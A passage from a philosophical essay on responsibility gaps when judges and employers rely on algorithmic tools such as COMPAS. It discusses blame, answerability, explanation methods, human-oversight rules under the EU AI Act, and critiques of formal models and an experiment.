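The warning that Wisconsin requires makes the judge harder to excuse on every view, but not equally. If she reads it, understands that she may not lengthen a sentence because of the score, and does so anyway, she knowingly does wrong, and even Rosen and Zimmerman can blame her. On Guerrero's principle, she is also to blame if the warning merely made her doubt the score, because she had the safer option of passing the sentence she would have passed without the score.

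Zimmerman's and FitzPatrick's views differ on whether the judge is to blame if she does not take in the warning. It appears in every report with a COMPAS assessment, and she may come to skip it as doctors skip familiar alerts. If she never consciously thinks about it while sentencing, Zimmerman would excuse her unless she knew that she was wrong to stop reading it. FitzPatrick could still blame her, because she had the text in front of her and was capable of understanding it.

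If nobody has published how many people with a high rating are arrested again in Wisconsin, FitzPatrick could not fault the judge for not knowing the figure. He could still object to her adding a year to the sentence without knowing it.

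## Whether anyone is left responsible

Suppose a judge in Wisconsin adds a year to a man's sentence because COMPAS labelled him high risk for violence. He would never have been violent, but she could not reasonably have known that. He has lost a year of his life to a mistake, and he may want to know who is responsible for it if the judge is not.

Many other people contributed to his sentence. Northpointe's researchers chose the factors and weights, and its managers sold the program. Wisconsin's Department of Corrections bought it and attached the scores to presentence reports. A probation agent filled in the questionnaire, and the state's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider the result.

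### What the others could foresee

The researchers could not have foreseen this particular mistake, because they had never heard of the man. But they knew their tool would mislabel many people, which is enough on the looser view of foresight. They also cannot use the excuse Matthias offered the designers of learning machines, who cannot predict what their systems will do. According to *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, some authors think opacity or complexity can also cause responsibility gaps, even if a system does not learn. But the COMPAS formula was secret only from outsiders, and its designers could work out the score for any set of answers.

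Building a tool is not wrong just because it will make mistakes, since judges make mistakes without it. The designers would be at fault if they ignored an easy way to improve it or let people use it without telling them how often it was wrong.

Northpointe's managers also knew who was buying the program. Although the company did not intend COMPAS for sentencing, it could foresee that judges who saw its scores in presentence reports would use them to choose sentences, and that some would misread them. Besides cautioning users, Northpointe could have printed the rearrest rates from its own studies beside each label.

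The purchaser knows best what a mistake will do to people. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016) notes that even a tool free from predictive bias can have a disparate impact, depending on how and where people use it. Someone wrongly labelled "high" gets a few counselling sessions he doesn't need if an agency uses the label to offer drug treatment, but another year in prison if a court uses it to lengthen sentences. The Department of Corrections knew that its reports went to sentencing judges, yet it supplied the scores before anyone had finished testing them in Wisconsin.

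The state's Supreme Court had less technical knowledge, but it knew this and still refused Northpointe's brief. An employer can be at fault in a similar way. Herbert's company could have tested its hiring system for racial bias much more easily than he could.

Excusing the judge therefore does not excuse everyone. Several people or institutions could have foreseen the kind of harm the man suffered, and some of them could have made it less likely with little effort.

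### Many hands and responsibility gaps

It may still be hard to say how much blame each of them deserves. Suppose the probation agent typed in an arrest that never happened, the department had cancelled its checks on data entry to save money, and Northpointe had ignored complaints about a confusing form. Each could have prevented the mistake, and each can blame the other two. This is the problem of many hands. The man cannot tell whom to blame, but thorough investigators might find out.

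In a responsibility gap, the investigation would find nobody to blame. The agent typed everything correctly, the company and the department tested the tool properly, and the judge understood the label, but the man was one of the people the tool gets wrong. Better records and clearer job descriptions would help with the problem of many hands but not with this. *From liability gaps to liability overlaps* makes a similar distinction in law between harms for which no one is liable and harms for which several people are.

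Not every harm without a culprit is a gap. Munch, Mainz and Bjerring (2023), in *The value of responsibility gaps in algorithmic decision-making*, use a definition by Johannes Himmelreich, on which a gap requires three things:

- A machine or other entity that can act but cannot be responsible does something.
- No one else is fully responsible for it.
- A normal person who had done the same thing would have been responsible.

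COMPAS only supplies a score, so it is doubtful whether it acts in Himmelreich's sense. But the last condition is a useful test for decision aids too. If a careful human expert had made the same wrong forecast about the man from the same facts, she would not have been to blame. His year in prison would then be a blameless harm with or without the computer. In April's case, by contrast, a human adviser who kept rejecting Black women because they were Black would deserve blame, but a biased program does not, and Herbert has an excuse. If the developers and the company have one too, using a program instead of a human adviser has left April with no one to blame.

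### Whether gaps exist and matter

Philosophers who believe in responsibility gaps argue by elimination. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* summarises their reasoning: designers and users lack the necessary control or knowledge, and the system cannot be responsible either, so nobody is.

Daniel Tigard rejects this conclusion. As Danaher (2022) explains in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Tigard thinks there is no gap if we can trace responsibility to some person. If we cannot, he thinks it would not be fitting to blame anyone, so the demand for someone to blame was a mistake. Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp similarly argue that the supposed gaps are cases of either indirect responsibility or blameless harm.

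People often trace responsibility for a harm to an earlier decision, but this works only if that decision was itself faulty. A drunk driver may be unable to control his car at the moment of the crash, but he is responsible because he chose to drink and drive, knowing that drinking would make him dangerous. A hospital committee that approves a well-tested diagnostic system has had no such warning, so it is not responsible for a harmful output merely because it chose to install the system. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* makes the related point that causing a harm is not enough for moral responsibility.

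Tigard's argument is stronger because it does not need a responsible person in every case. If everyone involved in April's rejection took reasonable care, her resentment has no proper target. Someone who still feels there must be a culprit is giving that feeling a lot of weight. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, argue that the debate about gaps continues an old disagreement about how much weight theories of responsibility should give to emotional reactions such as resentment.

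Peter Königs doubts that responsibility gaps are a serious problem even if they exist. *The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) describes his view as the claim that existing institutions can absorb the remaining uncertainty. Insurance, for example, can pay for a house destroyed by lightning even though nobody is to blame. April's case is different because her employer chose the hiring system and benefits from it, so she may reasonably expect more from the company than from a stranger, even if the company was not at fault.

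### Owing an answer without being at fault

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), argues that harms caused by AI leave too many responsible people, not too few. He means that they are answerable, not that they deserve blame. On his view, a person is answerable for a harm if she caused it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm, even if she did nothing wrong.

Kiener's main example is Bernard Williams's lorry driver, who is careful but runs over a child through bad luck. The driver would be callous if he told the parents that the death had nothing to do with him. Kiener thinks the parents have a right to hear how it happened, what precautions the driver took, and that he cares about what he did.

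He supports this with the philosopher John Gardner's idea that a reason we fail to act on does not disappear. If a father has a reason to take his children to the beach today and can't, he has a reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologise. Similarly, a driver whose precautions fail still has a reason to do the next best thing, which includes answering to the parents. Shoemaker disagrees that the driver is answerable, because the accident does not reflect the driver's judgement.

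Kiener's list of people who may be answerable for an accident with a self-driving vehicle includes software engineers, testers, compliance officers, interface designers and users. A similar list for a Wisconsin prison sentence would include Northpointe's researchers, the Department of Corrections and the judge. All of them should guard against needless imprisonment, but Kiener holds them answerable for it only if they also caused it. Judge Babler said that COMPAS had added six months to Paul Zilly's sentence, so its makers may owe Zilly an answer. Judge Horne said that the COMPAS score made no difference to Eric Loomis's sentence. If that is true, the makers don't owe Loomis an answer for the length of his sentence.

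This view allows for cases where nobody is to blame. Everyone on the list might truthfully answer that they did their best. Their answers can still be worth having, because the man might learn that his age accounted for most of his score, and a later judge might then give the score less weight.

Goetze also thinks that people can have duties after harms that were not their fault, through a connection he calls moral entanglement. A parent may apologise and pay when a child breaks a neighbour's window, even if the parent did nothing wrong. He thinks a designer can similarly owe a response to someone her system has harmed. In April's case, the hiring system's developers could explain the error, repair the system and help the company find other applicants it had wronged, whether or not they could have foreseen the bias.

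### Four kinds of gap

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), argue that the responsibility gap is a set of problems, not a single one. They distinguish four kinds, all of which could occur when a court uses a secret risk score:

- **Culpability:** There is nobody whom it would be just to blame or punish for the man's extra year in prison.
- **Moral accountability:** The judge cannot explain to the man why his score was high, because she does not know.
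- **Public accountability:** Officials cannot explain to the public how the tool affects sentences. The lawyers in the Loomis case could answer few of the justices' questions about it.
- **Active responsibility:** Nobody takes on the job of preventing such mistakes. The company leaves it to the courts, the courts leave it to the Department of Corrections, and the department never finishes its study.

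Closing one gap may leave the others open. If Northpointe published its weights, the judge could explain the score, but there might still be nobody to blame for a mistake. A fund for people wrongly imprisoned would close what a European Commission report, cited by Danaher, calls a compensation gap, but it would not explain anything. The gap in active responsibility is the most urgent, because closing it can prevent harm, whereas the others concern what people do after the harm.

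### Whose values a risk threshold expresses

In *Owning Decisions*, Zeiser (2024) thinks philosophers have paid too much attention to blame. He argues that decision aids mainly threaten attributability, the sense in which a decision expresses a person's own values. An attributability gap occurs when values implicit in a tool strongly influence a decision and the person making it has never endorsed those values.

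His example is Susan, a recruiter who values diversity, team spirit and specialist skills but is wary of workaholics. Her choice reflects these values if she reads every application herself, but if she follows a program's ranking without knowing how it weighs experience against education, the choice is only partly hers. This is true even if the program makes no factual mistakes, and even if it happens to share her values, because she doesn't know that it shares them. She could still deserve blame for relying on it carelessly.

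Zeiser argues that judges who use COMPAS do not make all the value judgements themselves. COMPAS does not recommend a sentence, but in Zeiser's view even descriptive tools contain values, for example in what they measure and which standard of fairness they meet. Biddle (2020), in *On Predicting Recidivism*, similarly argues that designing such systems requires trade-offs that reflect people's values.

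The threshold for a "high" label is a clear example. Suppose a judge at bail hearings jails everyone with that label and releases everyone else. Let *D* be the harm of jailing someone who would have behaved well, and *H* the harm of releasing someone who commits a crime. If *p* is the probability that a defendant would commit a crime, jailing him does less expected harm when

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*D*, or *p* > *D*/(*D* + *H*).

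If jailing someone needlessly is as bad as releasing someone who then commits a crime, the threshold for jailing should be a 50% chance that the person would commit one. If it is three times as bad, the threshold should be 75%. Choosing the threshold is therefore a moral decision about how many people it is acceptable to jail needlessly to prevent one crime.

Northpointe's "high" label starts at rank 8, whatever the probability of offending at that rank. Suppose that 40 of every 100 defendants at rank 8 would commit a crime. The judge in the example would jail all 100, 60 of them needlessly, which makes sense only if a crime is at least one and a half times as bad as a needless jailing. She may believe that a needless jailing is worse than a crime. Northpointe can say that it only sorted people into groups, and the judge can say that she was only being strict with dangerous defendants. Neither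 of them has decided that preventing 40 people from offending justifies jailing 60 others needlessly, so the decision doesn't reflect anyone's view of that tradeoff.

Judges often apply other people's values, as when a judge must impose a minimum sentence that he or she may think too harsh. But legislators debated and passed that law, so the public knows whose judgement it expresses and can vote them out, which it can't do with Northpointe. Zeiser accepts that everyone has to rely on other people's judgements to some extent, and that an attributability gap can be small or large.

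He suggests letting users see and endorse a tool's values, or adjust the tool to match their own. A court could give its judges the rearrest rate for every rank and let each judge set her own threshold. Her decisions would be more fully her own, but two defendants with the same score might be treated differently because their judges weigh mistakes differently. If a court wants consistency, it could set one threshold for all its judges and publish its reasons, though the values would then be the court's.

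### Blaming the nearest person

People who want someone to blame may wrongly choose the human closest to the machine, which protects the people who built the system or decided how to use it. Elish calls this a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Danaher notes that the person blamed typically had no say in how the system was built or used.

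Northpointe's advice to override some scores is sensible, but a user who cannot tell which scores are wrong has the authority to correct mistakes without the knowledge to do it. The option to override also makes it easier for the company to shift responsibility to her, because after any mistake it can say that she should have overridden the score.

The operator of the Therac-25 in Tyler could easily have become a moral crumple zone. She pressed the key that delivered the second beam, but the machine had reported an underdose and displayed a meaningless code. Blaming her would have drawn attention away from the manufacturer's software. A sentencing judge, by contrast, usually has time to get help, so she may deserve some of the blame she receives.

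Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, use the term "ethics sink" for an arrangement in which responsibility disappears. They argue that institutions create such failures through their own design decisions and that AI does not make them inevitable.

Schmitz and Bryson start from how a government office normally works. A civil servant who follows the rules carries little blame for a decision, and this is acceptable because someone above her answers for the rules. The chain of responsibility ends with elected officials. It breaks if she follows a computer's output and nobody above her can answer for the computer. But people decide which system to buy, what records it keeps and who must check it. Schmitz and Bryson warn that the belief that AI is unavoidably opaque can be self-fulfilling, because officials who believe it may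 buy systems that nobody can inspect.

Wisconsin's experience supports Schmitz and Bryson. The state accepted a secret formula, although studies suggest that simple public models predict reoffending about as well. Schmitz and Bryson would keep clear human lines of accountability, make sure staff can verify that a system works, and not introduce AI where it would undermine the office's legitimacy or stability. They want it to be evident that any institution permitting an ethics sink is negligent, so that the people who designed its procedures would be to blame. However, even a court with an open, well-tested tool will sometimes jail the wrong person through no one's fault.

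### Whether some gaps are welcome

Danaher argues that we should sometimes want a responsibility gap. He is concerned with tragic choices, in which every option breaks a serious obligation. A doctor with one ventilator and two dying patients will fail one of them whatever she does. She can tell herself that the choice was not really tragic, leave it to someone else, or make it herself and live with the guilt. If she leaves it to a colleague, he will suffer instead. Danaher suggests leaving some of these choices to machines, which do not suffer. The benefit is lost if people then blame the doctor for the machine's choice.

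The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objects that delegation does not reduce responsibility. If hospital managers let a program divide the budget and something goes wrong, they are as responsible as if they had divided it themselves, because they chose to use the program. Danaher replies that delegating can be fully justified even when the delegated choice has no good answer. He also thinks it is often unfair to hold people responsible for such tragic choices. He recognises that dishonest managers might call a choice tragic to avoid blame, so he wants them to justify delegation openly beforehand. Insurance funds could compensate people for unexpected harm.

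Danaher's argument hardly applies to a judge who uses a risk score, because she still has to make the decision herself. He also discusses the COMPAS dispute, in which defenders of algorithms argued that a formula forces people to choose openly between kinds of fairness, while a human judge can blur that choice. If they are right, using a formula makes tragic choices harder to ignore.

Munch and colleagues think that responsibility gaps can be desirable even when no choice is tragic. Suppose a government must decide whether officials or an AI system will process applications for financial aid, and both make equally many mistakes of the same kinds. Applicants will lose just as much of the money they are owed either way. But if officials process the applications, some officials will also be responsible for wronging applicants, whereas nobody has to be a wrongdoer if the AI does it.

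Munch and colleagues argue that being a wrongdoer is bad for a person even if it has no further consequences. If your daughter Anna and another girl, Dora, injured each other in a fight, and nobody could ever find out which of them started it, you would still hope that it wasn't Anna. They conclude only that there is some reason to welcome responsibility gaps, and that other reasons may outweigh it.

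The intuition about Anna is plausible, but it supports the case for responsibility gaps less than it seems to. A careful official who makes an honest mistake has done little wrong, so replacing her with a machine spares her very little. The benefit is larger if officials are lazy or prejudiced, but a government could also train them or replace them with better officials.

The applicants can also be worse off when nobody is responsible. Munch and colleagues acknowledge that people may need to know who is responsible to get redress or an explanation, or to prevent the mistake from happening again. Kiener would add that a person suffers a further harm if those who injured him treat the injury as bad luck that has nothing to do with them. Knowing that no official has to feel guilty will not console a woman who cannot pay her rent because a computer rejected her application. If the government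 chose the computer partly so that nobody would be responsible, she could reasonably blame the government for that.

### Two formal results

Some researchers have tried to prove when gaps must occur. Naumov and Tao, in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025), study procedures that end in yes or no. They count a person as responsible for the result if she had a strategy at some point that would have guaranteed the opposite result. A procedure has a gap if it can end in a result for which no single person is responsible.

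In one of Naumov and Tao's examples, a dean can decide a question alone or leave it to a committee of three, which votes by secret ballot. No committee member can guarantee either result, so none of them is responsible for the outcome. The dean is responsible even if the committee decides, because he could have decided the other way himself. Naumov and Tao prove that a procedure has no responsibility gaps if and only if, however it unfolds, one person can at some point secure either answer alone. They call such a procedure an elected dictatorship.

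A judge at a bail hearing has this power, so there is no gap in responsibility for the decision to release or jail someone. But the man in jail wants to know who is responsible for the mistake. Naumov and Tao also consider people with incomplete information, whom they count as responsible only if they knew how to prevent the result. In their example, Alice holds a long and a short straw and Bob picks one. Bob could have picked the other, but he did not know which was which, so he is not responsible for getting the wrong one. If the judge cannot know whether a defendant will offend, she is in Bob's position, so by this definition she is not responsible for being wrong.

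That conclusion is too generous to her, because the definition requires a strategy that is certain to work. Suppose reading the score properly would have raised her chance of a correct decision from 60% to 70%. She could have made the mistake less likely, which is enough under Beckers's definition, but not ruled it out. The theorem also holds only for yes-or-no decisions, so it does not apply to choosing the length of a sentence.

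The definition also treats some cases of many hands as gaps. Suppose a different committee of three, with no dean who could have decided instead, votes unanimously by secret ballot to dismiss a lecturer whom all three know to be innocent. No member alone could have saved him, so by this definition nobody is individually responsible, although most people would blame all three.

Tibebu and Shemtaga's theorem concerns groups of people and AI agents that influence one another. They require any fair division of responsibility to meet four conditions:

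- Only those who causally contributed to an outcome have a share.
- Nobody's share is larger than the probability that she could have assigned to the outcome beforehand.
- At least one person or system has a share above some minimum.
- The shares add up to 1.

They then consider a loop in which people and AI agents keep responding to one another. Each AI agent has an autonomy score from 0 to 1, based on how far it acts outside human approval and forms beliefs that its supervisors do not share. If the lowest score in the loop is *L*, they show that nobody in it can foresee certain outcomes with a probability above 1 − *L*. With *n* members, the shares add up to at most *n*(1 − *L*), so they cannot reach 1 if

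*L* > 1 − 1/*n*.

For example, if a loop has three members and *L* is 0.7, each can have a share of at most 0.3. The shares then total at most 0.9, so at least a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody. The proof assumes that each AI agent's behaviour is a mixture of what its human supervisors want and what it chooses independently, and that the loop settles into a stable state. Tibebu and Shemtaga confirmed the result on 3,000 randomly generated groups, but they acknowledge that this tests only whether their model is consistent, not whether it describes real systems.

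The theorem does not apply to a judge who uses a COMPAS score, because there is no loop. The program calculates the score and the judge reads it, but the program does not respond to her decision. Tibebu and Shemtaga say that responsibility can always be fully divided in such one-way arrangements.

However, their own conditions do not guarantee this. Suppose a judge releases a man who she thinks has a 20% chance of committing a violent crime, and he commits one. If the vendor and the Department of Corrections had made the same estimate, none of the three can have more than 20% of the responsibility. Their shares total at most 60%, so there is a gap even without a loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga's method of dividing responsibility works only if the individual probabilities add up to at least 100%, and here they don't.

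The trouble comes from treating responsibility as a fixed quantity and limiting each person's share to the probability of harm. If a man loads one of a revolver's six chambers, spins the cylinder and fires at someone, he has a one-in-six chance of killing his victim. But if the victim dies, the man is fully to blame, not one-sixth to blame. Several people can also each be fully responsible for one death, like the two assassins in Beckers's example. A judge who ignores a serious risk can be fully to blame for the result even if it was unlikely, and so can a vendor who hid that risk from her.

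## Whether explanations and oversight rules restore the user's knowledge

A judge who receives a risk score could foresee the results of her decision better if someone gave her the knowledge she lacks. She would also have less of an excuse for a mistake. She needs to know three things:

- what the output means, such as which event "high risk" refers to and over what period
- how reliable the output is for the defendant in front of her
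- what would probably happen if she acted on it

The effect of acting on a score is easy to overlook, because a prediction that a man will offend does not show how much a sentence would change the risk. Suppose two men each have a 40% chance of a new arrest, and supervision would cut the first man's chance to 20% but leave the second man's unchanged. A judge with one place on a supervision programme should give it to the first man, but cannot identify him from the scores because they are the same.

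### Giving the user reasons

Baum and colleagues want decision aids to give "reason explanations", which display the considerations behind each recommendation so that users can weigh them against their own. Philosophers distinguish normative reasons, which are facts that count for or against an action, from motivating reasons, which are the considerations someone acted on, whether or not they were true. For example, a woman may eat spinach because she wrongly believes it is a good source of iron. Baum and colleagues want the display to show motivating reasons, because a user looking for mistakes needs to see the false considerations too. By a program's motivating reasons they mean the information that helped determine its output, which does not assume that the program thinks.

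In the case of Herbert and April, a reason explanation could reveal a disagreement about the facts. If the hiring system ranked April low because its records showed little work experience, Herbert could check her CV. The explanation could also reveal a disagreement about whether the facts favor hiring her. Herbert may see April's qualifications as reasons to hire her, while the system treats the combination as a sign that she will soon leave. He could then decide whether two good years from April would be worth more to the company than five from someone else.

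Baum and colleagues think reasons are more useful than counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed the output. Suppose April's mother bribed Yale to admit her, and Herbert reads on the display that the system would have recommended April without the bribe. The system may only have removed the credit she would have received for attending Yale, or it may also have counted the bribe against her as a sign of dishonesty. Herbert might agree with the first reason and reject the second, but he can't tell from a counterfactual explanation which one applied.

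The reasons for an output mainly help users judge how reliable it is in a particular case. They can also show Herbert what he would be doing by following the recommendation. If April's race were among the reasons, he would know that he was discriminating. But reasons do not show how often recommendations based on similar reasons turn out well. A judge who learns that COMPAS rated a man high-risk because he is young and unemployed will not assume that he has a violent past, but she still does not know how likely he is to commit a violent crime.

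Users can sometimes judge a program's output without knowing the reasons for it. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, describe a program that wrongly flags an unarmed person as a threat. A security officer reviews the video and sees that the person has no weapon, so he does not need to know why the program made the mistake. Herbert would benefit more from reasons, because he cannot directly check how long April would stay.

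### When the stated reason is not the real one

The main difficulty with this proposal is that a stated reason may not be what produced the output. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that a neural network may give useful outputs without anything that resembles reasoning. They add that if it does contain something like reasoning, this may be spread across so many numerical values that nobody can find it, and even if someone did, it might be too complicated for people to understand.

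A method called LIME gets around these obstacles by building a simpler model that approximates the system for inputs similar to the case in question, and then explaining the simpler model. This can expose mistakes, such as a program classifying a picture as a wolf because there was snow in the background. Baum and colleagues suggest that developers could produce reason explanations in a similar way.

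However, a simpler model can match a system's outputs while relying on different features. Suppose a hiring system marks down applicants from certain postcodes, and most of those applicants also have short work histories. A simpler model that uses work history instead of postcodes might still reproduce most of the rankings, and it would attribute April's low ranking to a lack of experience. Herbert would check, find that she does lack experience, and reject her with more confidence. The explanation would also strengthen his excuse, because it would give him good reason to believe something false about what he was doing.

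Baum and colleagues reply that people's explanations of their own actions are useful even though they also simplify far more complex processes. This is true, but these explanations can also mislead. In the 1975 bail study mentioned earlier, judges said they weighed many factors but almost always followed the prosecutor.

Brand and Nannini (2023), in *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?*, argue that someone who approves an opaque recommendation can give no reason for it except that "the AI said so". They think an explanation allows her to adopt or reject the system's reasons, but only if it truthfully describes how the system reached its recommendation. If it does not, she is in some ways worse off than a user with no explanation, who at least knows that she does not understand the output.

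### Experiments on explanations

In early experiments, explanations helped people recognise an AI system's mistakes less than researchers had hoped. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) summarises two of these experiments. Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that people accepted more of an AI's recommendations when it explained them, but were no more accurate. Zhang and colleagues found that explanations other than displays of the AI's confidence could have no significant effect on trust and could make joint decisions less accurate.

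Accepting more of a system's advice can improve or worsen decisions, depending on how often the system is right. Suppose that explanations raise the share of right outputs people accept from 90% to 95%, and the share of wrong outputs they accept from 40% to 60%. If 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no outputs are right, the first change adds 45 correct decisions and the second removes 20. If only 600 are right, the first adds 30 and the second removes 80. The explanations would improve decisions with the more accurate system, even though they made users worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones.

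Daish and colleagues tested a different kind of explanation, which describes a system's bias to users. They recruited 48 American laypeople through Prolific. Half were Black and half white, with equal numbers of men and women. Participants read profiles based on COMPAS data from Broward County and decided whether to grant each person parole. The researchers altered the data so that race and sex were unrelated to criminal history.

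Each participant made 8 decisions alone, 16 with an AI's recommendation, and 32 with a recommendation and a chart. The chart showed how biased the AI was, which group the bias harmed, and how much each feature contributed to the bias. The researchers simulated the AI and its bias, made half of the recommendations correct, and generated the charts from random numbers.

Average accuracy was about 60% in all three conditions. Participants agreed with 58.9% of recommendations without the chart and 56.6% with it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Daish and colleagues counted agreement whether or not the AI was right, but the design makes it possible to separate the two. If participants accepted a share *r* of right recommendations and a share *w* of wrong ones, then

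agreement = (*r* + *w*)/2

accuracy = (*r* + 1 − *w*)/2.

Solving these equations with the published averages shows that participants accepted about 68% of right recommendations and 49% of wrong ones without the chart, and about 66% and 47% with it. They accepted slightly fewer recommendations of both kinds but were hardly any better at picking out the wrong ones. The charts could not have helped with that, because they showed random numbers, which contain no information about whether a recommendation is right.

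The study's main claim is that the charts made participants fairer. For each participant, the researchers calculated the difference in accuracy between decisions about Black and white candidates, ignoring which group's decisions were more accurate. The average difference fell across the three conditions, but the difference produced by chance alone would also fall.

| Condition | Decisions per person | Reported racial gap in accuracy | Gap expected by chance |
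|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 26.6 points | about 27 points |
| With recommendations | 16 | 16.7 points | about 19 points |
| With recommendations and charts | 32 | 11.1 points | about 14 points |

The last column assumes a participant with no racial bias who has a 60% chance of being right about each candidate. Someone who judges only four candidates of each race will often do better with one group by luck, and this evens out over more decisions. The reported gaps are no larger than those expected from luck alone. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and judged the extra variability non-significant, but based on these figures, the number of decisions could explain the whole improvement. The gaps between men and women follow the same pattern.

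Daish and colleagues also report that the share of parole denials that were correct rose from 45% when participants worked alone to 63% when they had the charts. The 45% is puzzling because half of the candidates reoffended and participants working alone were right 60% of the time, so more than half of all their denials must have been correct. The 45% is probably an average of each participant's own percentage, with each participant having denied parole only a few times.

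The charts were also hard to use. Participants identified the amount of bias correctly 65% of the time and its direction 60% of the time. On a 100-point usability scale, they rated the version with charts 65 and the version with recommendations alone 73. The study provides little evidence that fairness explanations improve decisions. A better test would give participants the same number of decisions in each condition and use charts that describe a real system.

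### Simpler models and better numbers

A court can avoid false explanations by using a formula simple enough to read, which Brand and Nannini call a "glass-box" model. For example, a tool might give a defendant one point for being under 25, one for each earlier arrest up to four, and one for a missed hearing. The list of points would be a complete explanation of the score. A judge could correct the score if someone had entered an arrest twice, and she could see how much of the score came from a record she had already considered.

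But she could not tell from the formula how many people with four points go on to offend. The judge in Dane County used a tool with published rules, and the trial found no significant reduction in her mistakes. Wood and Rebera also point out that opacity depends partly on the user. A small model may be clear to an engineer but confuse a judge with no training in statistics.

Printing rates beside the labels would do more to help a judge understand a score. A report might state that 35 of every 100 people with this score had a new arrest within two years, compared with 20 of every 100 defendants in the same court. The judge would then know what the tool predicted, over what period, and how the rate for this score compared with the court's overall rate. She could also compare the 35% with the level of risk she thought justified detention. The warnings that Wisconsin's Supreme Court required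 in Loomis provide none of this information.

A group's rate can still be wrong for one member. If a defendant has just had a stroke and cannot walk, his chance of committing a burglary is much lower than his score suggests. The judge should then depart from the rate, but she needs to be sure the new fact is as important as it seems. The court must also calculate the rates from its own recent cases, because figures from another state or decade may be misleading.

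Herbert also faces the problem that a system can be accurate on average and still treat one applicant unfairly. Biewer, Baum and colleagues (2023) propose a monitor that checks individual outputs. In their hypothetical example, a university computes a score for each PhD applicant from her grades, her test result and the ranking of her last university. An employee called Unica must reject applicants with low scores unless she finds something wrong with the scoring. Checking every application by hand would take too long, so the monitor flags suspicious ones for her.

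The monitor applies the principle that similar applicants should get similar scores. In simplified form, if *P*(*x*) is the score of applicant *x*, the rule is

|*P*(*x*) − *P*(*y*)| ≤ *f*(*d*(*x*, *y*)),

where *d* measures how much two applicants differ and *f* sets the largest acceptable difference in their scores. Suppose that one applicant scores 40, and that someone with almost the same grades, test result and university ranking would score 75. If *f* allows a difference of only 10 points for two people this similar, the monitor flags the score.

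A flag gives Unica a specific reason to doubt one output, which an average error rate cannot do. But somebody has to decide which applicants count as similar, which is partly a moral decision. The monitor would also miss unfairness that the system applies consistently. If the score gives too much weight to a university's ranking, every applicant from a low-ranked university will be at a disadvantage, but applicants with similar records will still get similar scores.

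### Judging first and learning from results

Users can also make their own judgment before they see the system's. If Herbert ranks the applicants first, he gets two opinions instead of one. In the earlier example, where he and the system make unrelated mistakes, they disagree about 38 of every 100 applicants, and the system is right about 24 of those and wrong about 14. Herbert should usually follow the system when they disagree, but he also knows which applicants deserve a second look. If he saw the system's list first, he might accept some of those 14 mistakes without noticing that he would have decided differently.

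Judging a case before seeing the system's answer takes longer, and people may defend an answer once they have committed to it. It also reveals disagreements with the system without settling them. Herbert had already shortlisted April when he saw the system's list, and he still couldn't tell whether he or the system was right. Mock jurors were kinder to a radiologist who had read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result, but their verdicts do not show that radiologists catch more brain bleeds this way.

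Feedback on outcomes could show users when to trust their own judgement. A judge might learn, for example, that defendants she released against a tool's advice were arrested no more often than those it rated as safe. But she couldn't make a similar comparison for defendants she jailed against its advice, because nobody knows what they would have done if released.

One judge's results also accumulate slowly. Suppose she has released 20 defendants against a tool's advice, and 12 were not arrested. Even if each defendant had a 50% chance of arrest, 12 or more of the 20 would avoid it about a quarter of the time. Her record is therefore weak evidence that she can spot the tool's mistakes. A court could learn more by pooling the results of all its judges and recording the reason for each override. It might then discover which reasons tend to be good, as Angelova and colleagues tried to do.

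### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, developers must design these systems, including their interfaces, so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

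Under the article, the design must enable an overseer to understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor its operation, interpret its output correctly, decide not to use the output, and stop the system. The article also mentions automation bias by name. *EU AI Act human oversight* explains that the design must enable her to remain aware that she may rely on the output automatically or too much.

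The strictest rule covers systems that identify people, for example by their faces. With some exceptions for policing and border control, nobody may act on an identification until two people have confirmed it separately. Requiring separate checks is more promising than just adding a second person. In Skitka's flight experiment, pairs made as many errors as individuals, but two people who check a face independently are less likely to repeat each other's mistakes.

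Article 14 does not apply yet, and the EU has postponed the high-risk rules. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the amendments postponing them came into force on 27 July 2026. The start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

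The article covers the meaning of an output and, less directly, its reliability. A developer who had to help judges interpret a "high" label correctly would almost certainly have to explain which event the label predicted. But an overseer may not be able to tell from a general account of a system's limits whether the system is wrong about the person in front of her, and the article does not specifically require an estimate of the effects of acting on the output.

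Awareness of automation bias may not help much either. Skitka's students followed wrong instructions even though they knew the computer was fallible, and teaching them about typical errors only partly helped. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that the Act's focus on the companies that provide AI systems does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a hospital that gives a doctor 30 seconds for each scan can cause automation bias even if the developer took care to prevent it.

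Proving that oversight works is also hard. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) warns that traditional compliance tests cannot easily handle requirements for human oversight. An inspector can confirm that a screen has an override button, but not that the user knows when to press it. One possible test would mix known mistakes into practice cases and count how many the overseer rejects. The inspector would also have to count how many correct outputs the overseer rejects, because otherwise someone who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

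### Oversight as a cover for bad tools

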